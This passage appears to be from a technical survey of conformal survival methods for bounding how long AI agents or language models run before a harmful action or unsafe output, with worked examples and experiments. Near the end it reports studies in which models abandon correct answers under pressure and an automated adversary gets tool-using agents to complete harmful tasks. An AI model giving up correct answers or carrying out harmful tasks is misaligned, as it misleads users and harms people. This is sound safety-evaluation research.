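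Davidov and colleagues tested their methods in six simulated settings modelled on clinical trials, in which 30% to 72% of the survival times were censored. Each setting had 50 trials with 1,000 calibration subjects, and the target was 90%. The naive, focused and fused bounds reached the target in all six settings, and the fused bounds were the highest of the three. The uncalibrated neural network fell short in three settings, as did the method from *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024), which fills in missing survival times with a best guess. In one setting the researchers also varied the length of the trial. The fused bounds stayed close to the target throughout, while the focused bounds came close only when there was little censoring.

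The comparison also included six real datasets, three of them on breast cancer. Censoring affected 42% and 43% of patients in two of the breast-cancer datasets and 87% in the third. The true survival times are unknown, so these datasets show only how high the bounds are. Fused calibration gave bounds about as high as the better of the naive and focused methods, and slightly higher than both on METABRIC, one of the breast-cancer datasets. The uncalibrated model and the method of Qi and colleagues sometimes gave higher bounds, but the simulations give reason to distrust those bounds.

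### Filling in the missing censoring times

Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, reconstruct the missing list instead. They train a model of the censoring time on separate data. For each calibration episode that ended in harm at time T, they then draw an artificial censoring time Ĉ from the part of the predicted distribution that lies beyond T:

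density of Ĉ at c = f(c | X) / P(C > T | X), for c > T,

where f is the predicted density of the censoring time. Censored episodes keep their recorded times. If the censoring model is exactly right, the completed records have the same distribution as real records with known censoring times, and either cutoff method can use them.

In the example, the evaluator would flip a new coin for each of the 30 early harms. About 15 would be assigned the long budget, which gives 40 harms in 500 long-budget episodes, the correct rate of 8%. The evaluator knows the coin's odds, so the fixed cutoff keeps its exact guarantee even though the original flips are lost.

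Qi and colleagues instead fill in the harm times, using a Kaplan–Meier curve that ignores the covariates. As Sesia and Svetnik point out, this requires a good approximation of the distribution that the evaluator wants to predict. When harm is rare, it also means making up far more data than filling in the censoring times does. In the example, 945 harm times are missing, but only 30 censoring times are in doubt.

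When the censoring model is estimated, the guarantee is asymptotic. Sesia and Svetnik derive finite-sample limits but call them too loose to be useful in practice. The error in the censoring model has to shrink faster than the calibration set grows, which suggests using more of the data for training. They report the smaller of the calibrated bound and the survival model's α-quantile to make the method doubly robust.

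The simulations used 100 covariates and 1,000 subjects each for training, calibration and testing. In the hardest of three settings, the method's coverage was slightly below the 90% target, while the uncalibrated model and the method of Qi and colleagues did worse. When the censoring model had much less training data, the new method lost its advantage in the hardest setting and also missed the target, but it still performed well in the two easier settings. The adaptive cutoff gave better results than the fixed one.

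### Weighting each harm by its time

A different choice of weight can remove the excess of early harms directly. Among episodes with covariates x and harm time t, a share P(C ≥ t | X = x) has a recorded harm, so each recorded harm should count 1/P(C ≥ t | X = x) times. Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets for Right-Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, calibrate bounds in this way. Their estimate of the miss rate has the same form as in focused calibration, but the weight is now

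wᵢ = 1/P(C ≥ Tᵢ | Xᵢ),

which depends on the harm time as well as the covariates. With correct weights, the estimate is approximately unbiased instead of cautious.

The method assumes that every possible harm time has some minimum chance of being observed. Agent evaluations break this assumption, because no harm after step 200 can appear in the example's log. The 30 early harms have weight 1 and the 25 later ones have weight 2, for a total weight of only 80, although they should represent 1,000 episodes. Capping the harm time at 200 also solves this problem. The 460 episodes that reached step 200 then have weight 2, and the total is 30 + 50 + 920 = 1,000. The estimated miss rate for a bound of 200 is 80/1,000, or 8%.

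The plain weighted estimate depends entirely on the censoring model and makes little use of the episodes censored along the way. Farina and colleagues therefore add a term for what those episodes reveal. Their augmented method picks the highest a for which the average over calibration episodes of

e (1{T ≥ q_a(X)} − (1 − α)) / P(C ≥ T | X) + ∫ (η(u) − (1 − α)) / P(C ≥ u | X) dM(u)

is at least zero. Here η(u) is the survival model's probability that an episode with these covariates that is still safe at time u will reach the bound. The term dM(u) is 1 if observation of the episode ended at u and 0 otherwise, minus the chance of this under the censoring model while the episode was still under observation.

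The censored episodes also provide information through a survival model. Suppose the model estimates that the 485 episodes that stopped at step 100 each had a 5 in 97 risk of causing harm over the next hundred steps. The expected number of harms among them by step 200 is then 25, and adding the 55 recorded harms gives 80 again. The augmented method combines this estimate with the weighted one so that each can correct the other. The coverage error from the two models is roughly the product of their individual errors, including errors in how fast their curves change, which is harder to estimate than the curves themselves. The guarantees of both versions are asymptotic.

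In simulations with 100 covariates and about 70% censoring, both versions had poor coverage when they relied on a Cox model whose assumptions were false. With random forests or a combination of several models, coverage was close to 90%, especially for the augmented version. Farina and colleagues then tested both versions on data from 1,240 arthritis patients, 191 of whom died during follow-up. Average coverage was slightly above the target for the plain version and slightly below it for the augmented one, but the researchers had to estimate coverage with the same kinds of weights.

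### Testing candidate times and resampling

Yi and colleagues (2025) put the same weights into a test of each possible harm time. Shin, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift*, set out the procedure. Let V(t) be the score that a new episode would have if its harm time were t, with high scores for surprising times. The p-value of t is

p(t) = (Σ wᵢ 1{Vᵢ ≥ V(t)} + w(t)) / (Σ wᵢ + w(t)),

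where the sums run over the recorded harms and w(t) is the new episode's own weight, 1/P(C ≥ t | X). The prediction set contains every t with p(t) > α. A score that counts both early and late times as surprising gives a two-sided interval, and one that counts only early times gives a lower bound.

The upper end of the set is unreliable because late times can re-enter it. Shin and colleagues' proof that the set is always a single interval has a gap here. For a very late t, V(t) exceeds every calibration score, and p(t) reduces to w(t)/(Σ wᵢ + w(t)). This ratio rises again as the chance of being observed until t shrinks. Shin and colleagues treat such a rise in p(t) as a sign of heavy censoring and recommend a lower bound when it occurs.

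*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* uses resampling instead of weights. It fits a survival model S(t | x) and uses S(T | X), the predicted probability of surviving beyond the actual harm time, as the score. If the model were exact, this score would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the 90% lower bound would be the time at which S(t | x) falls to 0.9. The method estimates the score's actual distribution by refitting the model on resampled data, then adjusts the 0.9 to match. Its guarantee is asymptotic, and Shin and colleagues say it also needs a correctly specified model and a lot of computation. In the paper's simulations, lower bounds reached their target more easily than upper bounds or two-sided intervals, whatever the censoring rate.

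Two-sided intervals do not require any assumption about censoring. Holmes and Marandon (2024), in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis*, give a two-sided interval only to subjects who closely resemble the uncensored ones, and a lower bound to everyone else. Their guarantee holds in finite samples if they use the naive lower bound. But each part of the procedure uses half of the permitted miss rate, and they recommend a purely one-sided method when censoring is heavy, as it is in most agent evaluations.

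### How the methods compare

All the methods in the table assume conditionally independent censoring.

| Method | Guarantee | Type of bound | What must be estimated well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused and fused calibration (Davidov and colleagues) | Finite-sample, with high probability, minus an error term | Lower only | Chance that harm is recorded, or quantiles of the harm time |
| Imputed censoring times (Sesia and Svetnik) | Asymptotic | Lower only | Distribution of the censoring time, or the α-quantile of the harm time |
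| Inverse-probability weighting (Farina and colleagues) | Asymptotic | Lower or two-sided | Distribution of the censoring time |
| Augmented weighting (Farina and colleagues) | Asymptotic | Lower or two-sided | Distribution of either time; the errors multiply |
| Weighted p-values (Yi and colleagues) | Finite-sample if the weights are known, otherwise minus an error term | Lower or two-sided | Distribution of the censoring time |
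| Resampling (*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis*) | Asymptotic | Lower or two-sided | Model of the harm time |

Shin and colleagues compared the weighted p-values of Yi and colleagues with their own version, which also corrects for a change in the mix of covariates. The target coverage was 90%, and censoring ranged from 20% to 80%. With 300 subjects and no change in the mix, both methods had coverage between 89.2% and 95.4%. When the mix changed, with 800 subjects and 80% censoring, the original method's coverage fell to 69.7% in one setting, while the corrected method's reached 93.6%.

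The changed mix can't be the whole explanation, because the original method still covered 88.4% with the same change and the same censoring rate but only 300 subjects. More data should not make a sound method worse, so the choice of tuning parameters probably contributed. Shin and colleagues say the original method is sensitive to that choice.

They also calibrated both methods on 1,546 breast-cancer patients from Rotterdam and tested them on 686 German patients. Among the 44% of German patients whose relapse or death was recorded, the original method covered 83.6% and the corrected one 93.3%. Average interval lengths across all the German patients were 142 and 165 months, respectively. Patients with a recorded relapse or death tend to have shorter survival times than the rest, so coverage among all patients may differ.

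### Which agent logs need these methods

Many agent evaluations can avoid the problem by recording each episode's planned limit. If every episode without harm ran until its planned limit, that limit is the censoring time for all episodes, and the cutoff method applies. The limit must be in the same unit as the harm time. Suppose an evaluator counts harm time in steps but stops each episode once it has spent five dollars. If the agent deletes a file at step 40 after spending two dollars, nobody knows at which step the money would have run out. The evaluator then needs to either use one of the methods above or measure harm time in dollars.

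These methods are also necessary when episodes often end for unplanned reasons, such as sandbox crashes, network failures or outages at the model's provider. The covariates must then account for any link between these endings and harm. Covariates known at the start may not be enough if the risk of a crash depends on what happens during the episode, such as growing memory use. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) computes censoring weights from covariates recorded up to the end of observation.

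If crashes are rare and the planned budgets are on record, the evaluator can take a simpler approach and count each crash as a harm, then apply the cutoff method to the planned budgets. The result is a lower bound on the time until a harm or a crash, whichever comes first, so it is also a valid lower bound on the time until harm. This approach needs no assumption about why crashes happen, as long as the budgets were random given the covariates. If 1% of the episodes in the deletion example would crash before step 200, the combined rate of harms and crashes would be at most 9%, and the 90% bound would typically still be 200 steps.

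## The test on language models: how many responses until an unsafe one

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has produced only safe responses can still produce an unsafe one later. Davidov and colleagues call the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one the time-to-unsafe-sampling. This is the harm time T for an episode in which an evaluator repeatedly sends one prompt to a model. They study ordinary prompts rather than deliberate attacks, because even an ordinary prompt becomes risky once enough users send it.

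Computing the bound for a new prompt takes one call to a prediction model, without sampling or checking any responses to that prompt. An operator could therefore use the bound to decide which prompts need more resource-intensive safety checks.

### From a failure rate to a number of responses

When T is geometric, with the same unsafe probability p for every response, the highest valid bound for the prompt is

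log(1 − α) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With α = 0.1, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a bound of 106 responses, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 1,054. The formula converts p to any quantile of T and back, so a model that predicts p for a prompt also predicts every quantile of T. Davidov and colleagues train their models to predict p, using the share of unsafe responses among 500 responses to each training prompt.

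The responses to a prompt are plausibly independent if each comes from a fresh call with the same settings. If the model can see its earlier responses, independence fails and no single p describes the prompt. T is still defined as the number of responses until the first unsafe one, and the coverage guarantee still holds, because its proof treats everything that happens with one prompt as a single observation and requires independence only between prompts.

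### Spending a limited number of responses

The evaluator chooses the censoring times, subject only to a total budget of B responses, on average, for the n calibration prompts.

Suppose the budget allows an average of 100 responses per prompt. An evaluator who samples every prompt 100 times learns nothing about later responses and can't support a bound much above 100. Sampling a random tenth of the prompts 1,000 times each uses the same total number of responses and supports bounds up to 1,000. Each sampled prompt then represents ten prompts, so its weight is 10.

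The baseline in Davidov and colleagues' study draws every prompt's limit from the same geometric distribution, with mean B/n. With a mean of 100, only about 0.7% of prompts get a limit of 500 or more, so a prompt with a candidate bound of 500 has a weight of about 150.

Their main method samples each prompt either up to a useful limit or not at all:

1. For each calibration prompt, use the trained model to predict a fairly late quantile of T. Cap it at M responses and call the result f(x).
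2. Choose a sampling probability π for each prompt, such that the expected total number of responses is at most B.
3. Flip a coin with that probability. If it succeeds, set the limit C to f(x) and sample until the first unsafe response or the limit. Otherwise set C to 0 and skip the prompt.
4. Give the prompt the weight w = 1/π.
5. Take a family of candidate bounds q_a(x) that rise with a, none of them above f(x), and estimate the miss rate of each as

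α̂(a) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ 1{Tᵢ < q_a(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}.

As in the adaptive cutoff method, the evaluator keeps raising a as long as the estimate stays at or below α. The adaptive method divides by the sum of the weights, which helps when the weights are estimated. Here the evaluator knows the coin's odds exactly, so dividing by n gives an estimate that is right on average.

The quantile in step 1 has to be late enough that the final bound lies below it. Davidov and colleagues suggest the 20% quantile for a 90% target and a reasonably accurate model, but their experiments use the 56% quantile. For a geometric distribution, the 56% quantile requires nearly four times as many responses per sampled prompt as the 20% quantile, unless the cap M limits the number. If the level is too low, the bounds are still valid but lower than necessary.

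Davidov and colleagues choose the sampling probabilities that minimise the average weight w̄ within the budget, because a lower average weight reduces the variance of the estimate. If every prompt has the same true miss rate m, that variance is (m × w̄ − m²)/n. With 20,000 prompts and a miss rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for an average weight of 2 and 0.7 for an average weight of 10. The optimal π is proportional to 1/√f(x), up to a maximum of 1.

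In an example with 1,000 prompts and a budget of 100,000 responses, half of the prompts need 100 responses each and the other half need 900. A simple rule that gives every prompt an expected 100 responses would sample all the 100-response prompts and one in nine of the 900-response prompts, for weights of 1 and 9 and an average of 5. The square-root rule samples one in two of the 100-response prompts and one in six of the 900-response prompts, or about 250 and 83 prompts, for weights of 2 and 6 and an average of 4. If 20 of the 250 and 9 of the 83 produce an unsafe response before their candidate bound, the estimated miss rate is (20 × 2 + 9 × 6)/1,000 = 9.4%. The candidate passes because a 90% target allows a miss rate of up to 10%.

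### Why the limit may not depend on the responses

A limit can depend on the prompt, because the weights correct for that, but not on the responses to that prompt. A limit that depended on the responses would carry information about the harm time that the weights don't account for.

Suppose an evaluator samples a prompt up to 100 times and raises the limit to 200 only if all 100 responses were safe. If 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe, the first unsafe response comes before number 200 in 18% of episodes. But it does so in only 9% of the episodes with a recorded limit of 200, because every episode with an unsafe response in the first 100 kept its limit of 100. The evaluator would therefore underestimate the miss rate by half.

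Stopping at the first unsafe response causes no such problem, since the planned limit is still recorded. The prediction model can also help set the limits, because it was trained on other prompts. Under the square-root rule, each prompt's sampling probability depends on all the other calibration prompts, because they share a budget. Davidov and colleagues extend the earlier proof to cover this dependence.

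### The guarantee and the size of the weights

Let γ be the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n).

The guarantee holds for any language model, any distribution of prompts, any audit function and any prediction model. With 20,000 calibration prompts and 90% confidence, the error term is 3.9 percentage points if no weight exceeds 2, and 15.4 points if the largest weight is 10. Reducing the error term to one point would take about 300,000 prompts, even with weights of at most 2.

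The cap M controls γ, because no weight can exceed M divided by the average budget per prompt, or 1 if that is larger. An evaluator who wants weights of at most 2 can therefore set M to twice the average budget. Higher bounds require either more responses or larger weights.

This error term depends on the largest weight, not the average, so giving every prompt the same sampling probability would minimise it. In the example with 1,000 prompts, every weight would then be 5, whereas the largest weight under the square-root rule is 6. The square-root rule therefore gives a slightly weaker proven guarantee but a more precise estimate of the miss rate.

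### The synthetic experiment

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 artificial prompts with known rates of unsafe responses. The rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for 90% of the prompts, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. They used 45% of the prompts for training, 45% for calibration and 10% for testing, and capped the weights at 10. They repeated the calibration 20 times with new coin flips and new responses.

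The uncalibrated model's coverage did not reach the 90% target. The baseline with geometric limits fell well short of the target at small budgets and overshot it at large ones. All-or-nothing limits without a cap brought coverage close to 90% except at small budgets, but coverage varied a lot between repetitions. Adding the cap kept coverage near 90% at every budget, and the square-root rule gave the smallest variation. Repeating the experiment with 20 different splits into calibration and test prompts gave similar results.

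As the budget grew, the full method's bounds became about as high as those of an ideal model that knows the true quantiles. They also approached the bounds from ordinary conformal calibration with an unlimited budget, where sampling continues until every prompt has produced an unsafe response.

Another test fixed the budget at 1,000 responses per prompt and varied the largest weight. Larger weights gave higher bounds but less stable coverage. The square-root rule with weights up to 100 was about as stable as the simpler capped rule with weights up to 10, and gave much higher bounds.

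### The experiment on toxic completions

In the second experiment, Davidov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the first half of each sentence in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for studying toxic output, and had it write the rest. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored each completion, and those scoring above 0.5 counted as unsafe.

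The experiment used half of the prompts for training, a tenth for validation, a fifth for calibration and a fifth for testing. Training alone required about 25 million responses, 500 for each prompt. The average calibration budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt, and the largest weight was 2. The cap M was therefore twice the average budget, so no bound from the full method could exceed 2,400 responses. Calibration with the full method took about four minutes on six graphics processors at the smallest budget, and under two hours on four processors at the largest.

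To measure coverage, the researchers sampled responses to each test prompt up to its bound, with a maximum of 2,400. This was enough to measure the full method's coverage directly. The other methods could produce bounds above 2,400, so the researchers could only put upper and lower limits on those methods' coverage.

The full method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget, with little variation over five runs. The uncalibrated model was too cautious, whereas it had been too optimistic on the artificial prompts. The baseline with geometric limits gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets but matched the full method's bounds at large ones, so careful allocation matters most when responses are scarce. At large budgets, both methods gave higher bounds than the uncalibrated model.

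All five runs used the same calibration prompts, so the small variation between runs comes only from randomness in the coin flips and the responses. Drawing different prompts would add more variation. Davidov and colleagues note that the guarantee is an average over prompts, so it may not hold for prompts selected because their bounds are high, and that it assumes new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Either deliberate attacks on the model or ordinary changes in what users ask can break that assumption.

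### When the classifier is wrong

The researchers had no human labels, so Detoxify judged the test responses as well as the calibration responses. The measured coverage of about 90% therefore applies to the first response that Detoxify flags, and it would be the same even if Detoxify misjudged many responses.

False alarms from the classifier make the bound too low, especially when unsafe responses are rare. If a prompt's true unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the classifier also flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses, most flags are false alarms. The highest valid bound on the time to the first flag is then 96 responses, while the highest valid bound on the time to the first unsafe response is 1,054.

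Missed unsafe responses are more dangerous because they make the bound too high. If half go unnoticed at random, a bound with 90% coverage for the first flagged response has only about 81% coverage for the first unsafe one.

An evaluator can correct for this with a lower limit on how often the classifier succeeds. Suppose it recognises the first unsafe response with probability at least s, whatever the prompt and however late the response comes. If an unsafe response comes before the bound L, then a flag also comes before L with probability at least s. Hence

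P(T < L) ≤ P(a flag comes before L) / s.

With s = 0.5, calibrating at a miss rate of 5% instead of 10% restores 90% coverage for truly unsafe responses, even if the responses depend on each other. This correction rests on a probability argument, and Davidov and colleagues did not test it.

Finding s is difficult. If the classifier misses one unsafe response in every 10,000, a person has to read about 10,000 responses to find one miss. The errors may also not be random. A classifier that looks for insults may miss every politely worded threat, in which case s is zero for prompts that produce such threats.

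### From text to actions

An evaluator can apply the method to agents in two ways. The first is to count how many times an agent attempts the same task before an attempt causes harm. If the environment is fully reset before each attempt, an attempt takes the place of a response and little else changes. The second is to count the steps within one attempt. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the harm time may not follow a geometric distribution, and a model trained on a single failure rate per task may predict badly. Nobody has tested how high the bounds would be in this case.

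Designed limits also work for agents if the evaluator draws each step limit before the episode starts and hides it from the agent. A language model that answers one prompt at a time cannot react to how many responses remain, but an agent that knows it has 50 steps left may hurry or take risks, which would make its harm time depend on the limit.

Agent episodes also cost far more than short completions from a small model. An evaluator with 1,000 episodes has far fewer than the 300,000 that the theorem needs for an error of one point. The fixed cutoff method's exact guarantee is more useful here, and that method can use the same random limits.

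Recognising harm is also harder when a model acts. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's errors can spread to tools, other systems and the physical world. They cite a benchmark of 16 agents with a score of 68.4% for content safety but only 30.4% for behavioural safety. A long time to the first toxic sentence is therefore weak evidence about the time to the first harmful action. The open problems they list for agents include estimating safety probabilities from dependent records and keeping guarantees valid as deployment conditions drift.

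### Survival studies without a coverage guarantee

Other researchers have applied survival analysis to longer interactions with language models, but without calibrated bounds. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how many challenges a model withstands before it abandons a correct answer. They tested nine models on 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only conversations in which the first answer was right. They then put pressure on the model with up to eight follow-up messages, for example by claiming that experts disagree. They treated the first incorrect answer as the event and censored conversations that had none by the eighth turn. The data contained 36,951 turns.

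Abrupt changes in meaning from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. Conversations with more total change had a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of adaptation. The pooling effect described earlier could also explain this, since conversations that have gone through many changes without a wrong answer are more likely to involve an easy question or a model that rarely changes its answer.

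The best survival models had a concordance index of 0.874. This is roughly the probability that, of two conversations, the model assigns the higher risk to the one that fails first, and guessing would give 0.5. A high index does not make a predicted time a valid bound. Because the index depends only on ranking, doubling every predicted time would leave it unchanged, but many more failures would come earlier than predicted. Li and colleagues also report the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities. It rewards accurate probabilities but doesn't guarantee coverage either.

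Turning this study into a conformal one would be fairly easy for any one of the nine models. Every conversation had the same limit of eight turns, so an evaluator could calibrate a bound of up to eight turns without any weights. The covariates would have to change, because a bound given at the start of a conversation can use only what is known then, and the measures of changing meaning depend on later messages. Li and colleagues use these measures in a monitor that updates the estimated risk at every turn. It flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts.

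*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with tools. An automated adversary tried to get an agent to complete a harmful task, using up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each. The harm time was the number of strategies up to and including the first successful one. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and covered 44 behaviours in four wordings each.

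The researchers plotted the share of tasks on which the adversary had succeeded after each of the ten strategies, and added up the ten shares into a single score. If the adversary succeeds on half of the tasks with the first strategy and never on the others, the score is 5. If it succeeds on the same half only with the tenth strategy, the score is 0.5, although the final success rate is the same.

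Adversaries were much more successful when they could keep trying. One target, Qwen3-Next, scored 35.1 out of 100 on completing harmful tasks after a single request, and 72.7 when the adversary could try ten strategies. Talokar and colleagues also compared seven languages, using a Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each harmful behaviour. Attacks in languages with less training data did not consistently succeed more often, contrary to many earlier findings on chatbots.

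A conformal bound on this harm time would apply only to the adversary that produced the data, since a more capable one might need fewer strategies. An evaluator would also have few independent calibration cases, at most 44, because the four wordings of each behaviour are closely related. With a model that predicts the same time for every behaviour, the 90% bound is the fourth smallest harm time. If the first strategy succeeded on four or more behaviours, the bound would be one strategy, which does not guarantee that the agent withstands even the first attempt.

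## What the guarantee says about one episode, a subgroup and a whole deployment

The 90% attached to a bound is an average over new episodes and, in the basic guarantee, over the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. An operator often needs a more specific figure, such as how often the bound holds for tasks that involve a production database.

### Four kinds of coverage

Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are routine and never lead to harm before step 200. The other 10% are dangerous and always lead to harm at step 50. The evaluator reports a lower bound of 100 steps for every task, which holds for all routine tasks and fails for all dangerous ones. This counts as 90% coverage if coverage is averaged over all tasks, but not if 90% coverage is required within each type of task.

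| Kind of coverage | Requirement for a 90% target | Does the 100-step bound meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The bound holds with 90% probability, averaged over calibration sets and new episodes | Yes |
| Conditional on the calibration data | With probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator draws a calibration set whose bound holds for at least 90% of new episodes | Yes |
| Within named groups | The bound holds for at least 90% of new episodes in each group | No, it holds for none of the dangerous tasks |
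| At every covariate value | The bound holds with 90% probability for each exact combination of covariates | No |

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, so an unlucky calibration set can give less than the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues quantify this variation for the case where every harm time is known. If the n calibration episodes are independent, coverage across calibration sets has a mean of about 1 − α and a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For 1,000 episodes and a 90% target, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so roughly 70% of calibration sets give coverage between 89% and 91%.

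Coverage conditional on the calibration data limits the risk of an unlucky draw to a chosen tolerance δ. Statisticians call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. To obtain it, the evaluator aims for coverage slightly above the target. With δ = 10% and a model that predicts the same step for every task, they would report the 88th smallest of 1,000 harm times instead of the 100th. Davidov and colleagues give such a guarantee for language models, with an added error term. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) develops such bounds for general right censoring.

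Exchangeability alone does not give a PAC guarantee. Suppose a pool holds 1,001 tasks, each with a fixed harm time, and the evaluator calibrates on 1,000 of them. The calibration set then determines whether the bound holds for the one remaining task, so coverage is either 0% or 100%.

### Why coverage cannot hold at every covariate value

Ideally, a bound would satisfy P(T ≥ L(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x. Candès and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that no useful bound can do so without assumptions about harm times. Take any distribution of covariates and censoring times, and suppose a procedure meets the condition for every possible distribution of harm times. Then

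P(L(x) = 0) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x, except for values that occur with positive probability. With a 90% target, the bound is zero at least 90% of the time. An evaluator could do as well without any data, by reporting zero with 90% probability and an arbitrarily high number otherwise.

To see why, suppose a range of covariates is so narrow that the calibration set almost certainly contains no episode from it. Tasks in this range might behave like similar tasks outside it, or they might all cause harm immediately. The records look the same either way, so the procedure gives the same bounds. If harm is immediate, only a bound of zero holds, so the procedure must report zero there with probability at least 1 − α. It must therefore report zero at least as often when the tasks are harmless. The same argument applies to every such range.

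Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar argument for uncensored data. They stress that the result applies to every distribution with continuous covariates, including well-behaved ones. Randomised budgets do not help, because the theorem holds even if the evaluator knows the distribution of the covariates and censoring times. The exception for values with positive probability covers a task type from a short list, but not full prompts, which rarely repeat.

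### Coverage within groups

An evaluator can guarantee coverage for groups named before looking at the calibration set. In Candès and colleagues' version, the evaluator computes the weighted quantile η(x) separately from each group's calibration episodes. The evaluator can still fit the models of harm and censoring on data from all groups together. If the evaluator knows the weights, each group has its own exact guarantee.

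In the coding and database example, harm occurs before step 200 in 4% of coding episodes and 12% of database episodes. With a 90% target and a model that predicts the same step for every task, ordinary calibration gives both types a bound of 200. Coverage is then 92% overall but only 88% for database tasks. Calibrating each type separately leaves the coding bound at 200. For database tasks, it uses the 100 episodes with a long budget, 12 of which include a harm, and the bound drops to the time of the tenth harm.

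Each group needs enough episodes of its own. For 90% coverage, at least 9 must reach the cutoff, or the group's bound is zero.

If the evaluator can't name the dangerous group in advance, they can protect it by raising the overall target. An overall miss rate of at most 1% limits the miss rate to 10% in any group that makes up a tenth of episodes, even if every miss falls in that group. But when the model can't distinguish dangerous tasks from routine ones, the higher target lowers the bound for both. In the example with routine and dangerous tasks, a 99% target would lower it to 50 steps for all tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous covariates and no assumptions about the distribution, no method that protects all groups of a given size can do much better.

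An accurate model can also bring coverage close to the target for nearly all tasks. Candès and colleagues show that if the model's α-quantile converges to the true one, the share of tasks with coverage noticeably below 1 − α goes to zero. When they divided the UK Biobank patients into ten groups by predicted risk, coverage was close to the 99% target across the groups. But a small, dangerous subgroup can go unnoticed within one of these groups, and the model has the least data on rare tasks.

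### Flagging low-risk tasks

An operator may only need a list of tasks that are safe enough to run unattended for a given time, not a bound for every task. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) gives a method for drawing up similar lists of low-risk patients, which can also be applied to agents.

1. Fix a time t and a permitted error rate α in advance.
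2. For each new task with covariates x, test the hypothesis that harm comes by time t. The p-value is

p = (1 + Σ wᵢ 1{Tᵢ ≤ t, S(Tᵢ | Xᵢ) ≥ S(t | x)}) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where the sums run over the recorded harms, S is the survival model and wᵢ = 1/P(C > Tᵢ | Xᵢ).

3. Sort the p-values of all m new tasks. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flag the k tasks with the smallest p-values. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries.

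In large samples, the expected share of flagged tasks that cause harm by time t is then at most α if the censoring model is accurate. This holds even if the survival model is poor, although the method may then flag few tasks or none.

Agent records need a cap on the harm time here too. In the deletion example, the recorded harms before step 200 have a total weight of 80. If the survival model ignores the covariates, every p-value for harm before step 200 is 81/81 = 1, and the method flags nothing. Capping the harm time at 200 raises the total weight to 1,000 and lowers the p-value to 81/1,001, or about 8%, so at α = 10% the method flags every task. Flagging every task is correct because only 8% of episodes cause harm that early. Only this argument, and no experiment, supports the capped version.

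In one of Sesia and Svetnik's simulations, the aim was to list patients so that at least 80% of those listed would survive beyond a given time. A survival model trained on unrepresentative data, used alone, listed every patient, and only 54% survived that long. With the same model, the new method listed no one. With an accurate model, it listed about half the patients, and almost all of them survived beyond that time. This nearly matched the result of an ideal method that used the true probabilities. In other simulations, the new method's lists missed the target when the censoring model had too little training data.

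### Selecting tasks because their bounds are high

Suppose an operator instead computes ordinary bounds for many tasks and runs only the tasks with the highest bounds. Some of these tasks are safe, but others have high bounds only because the model overestimates their time to harm. Such errors are more common among the selected tasks than among all the tasks.

For example, suppose 900 tasks have a bound of 100 steps and another 100 have a bound of 200. Harm occurs before the bound in 18 of the 900 and in 80 of the 100. Overall coverage is 90.2%, as the evaluator stated, but it is only 20% for the 100 tasks with the longer bound, which are the ones the operator runs.

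To prevent this, the evaluator can calibrate only on episodes that the same rule would have selected. If the rule is a fixed threshold on the model's prediction, this is ordinary group-wise calibration. A rule such as "run the ten tasks with the highest predictions" is harder to handle, because whether a task is selected depends on the other tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove coverage for selected cases when the rule does not depend on the order of the episodes. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) considers rules that depend on both the calibration set and the whole batch of new cases.

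Choosing among methods can cause a similar problem. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, point out that picking the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee, and propose a more stable way to choose. With lower bounds, the highest bound gives the smallest set. If an evaluator computes two 90% bounds for each task and reports the higher one, the miss rate can reach 20%.

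### Rare harm and many episodes

For serious harms, an operator will want a miss rate well below 10%. But with n equally weighted calibration episodes, the operator cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). At that limit, the bound depends on the worst calibration score, so one early harm can lower the bound drastically.

Only episodes that reach the cutoff count towards n. In the deletion example, about 500 reach step 200, so the lowest certifiable miss rate is 1/501, or about 0.2%. With unequal weights, this rate is the new episode's share of the total weight, which for the database tasks is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%.

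A PAC guarantee takes more data. With 999 uncensored episodes and a target of 99.9%, the true miss rate can exceed 0.1% for up to 37% of calibration sets. Reducing that share to 10% takes 2,302 episodes.

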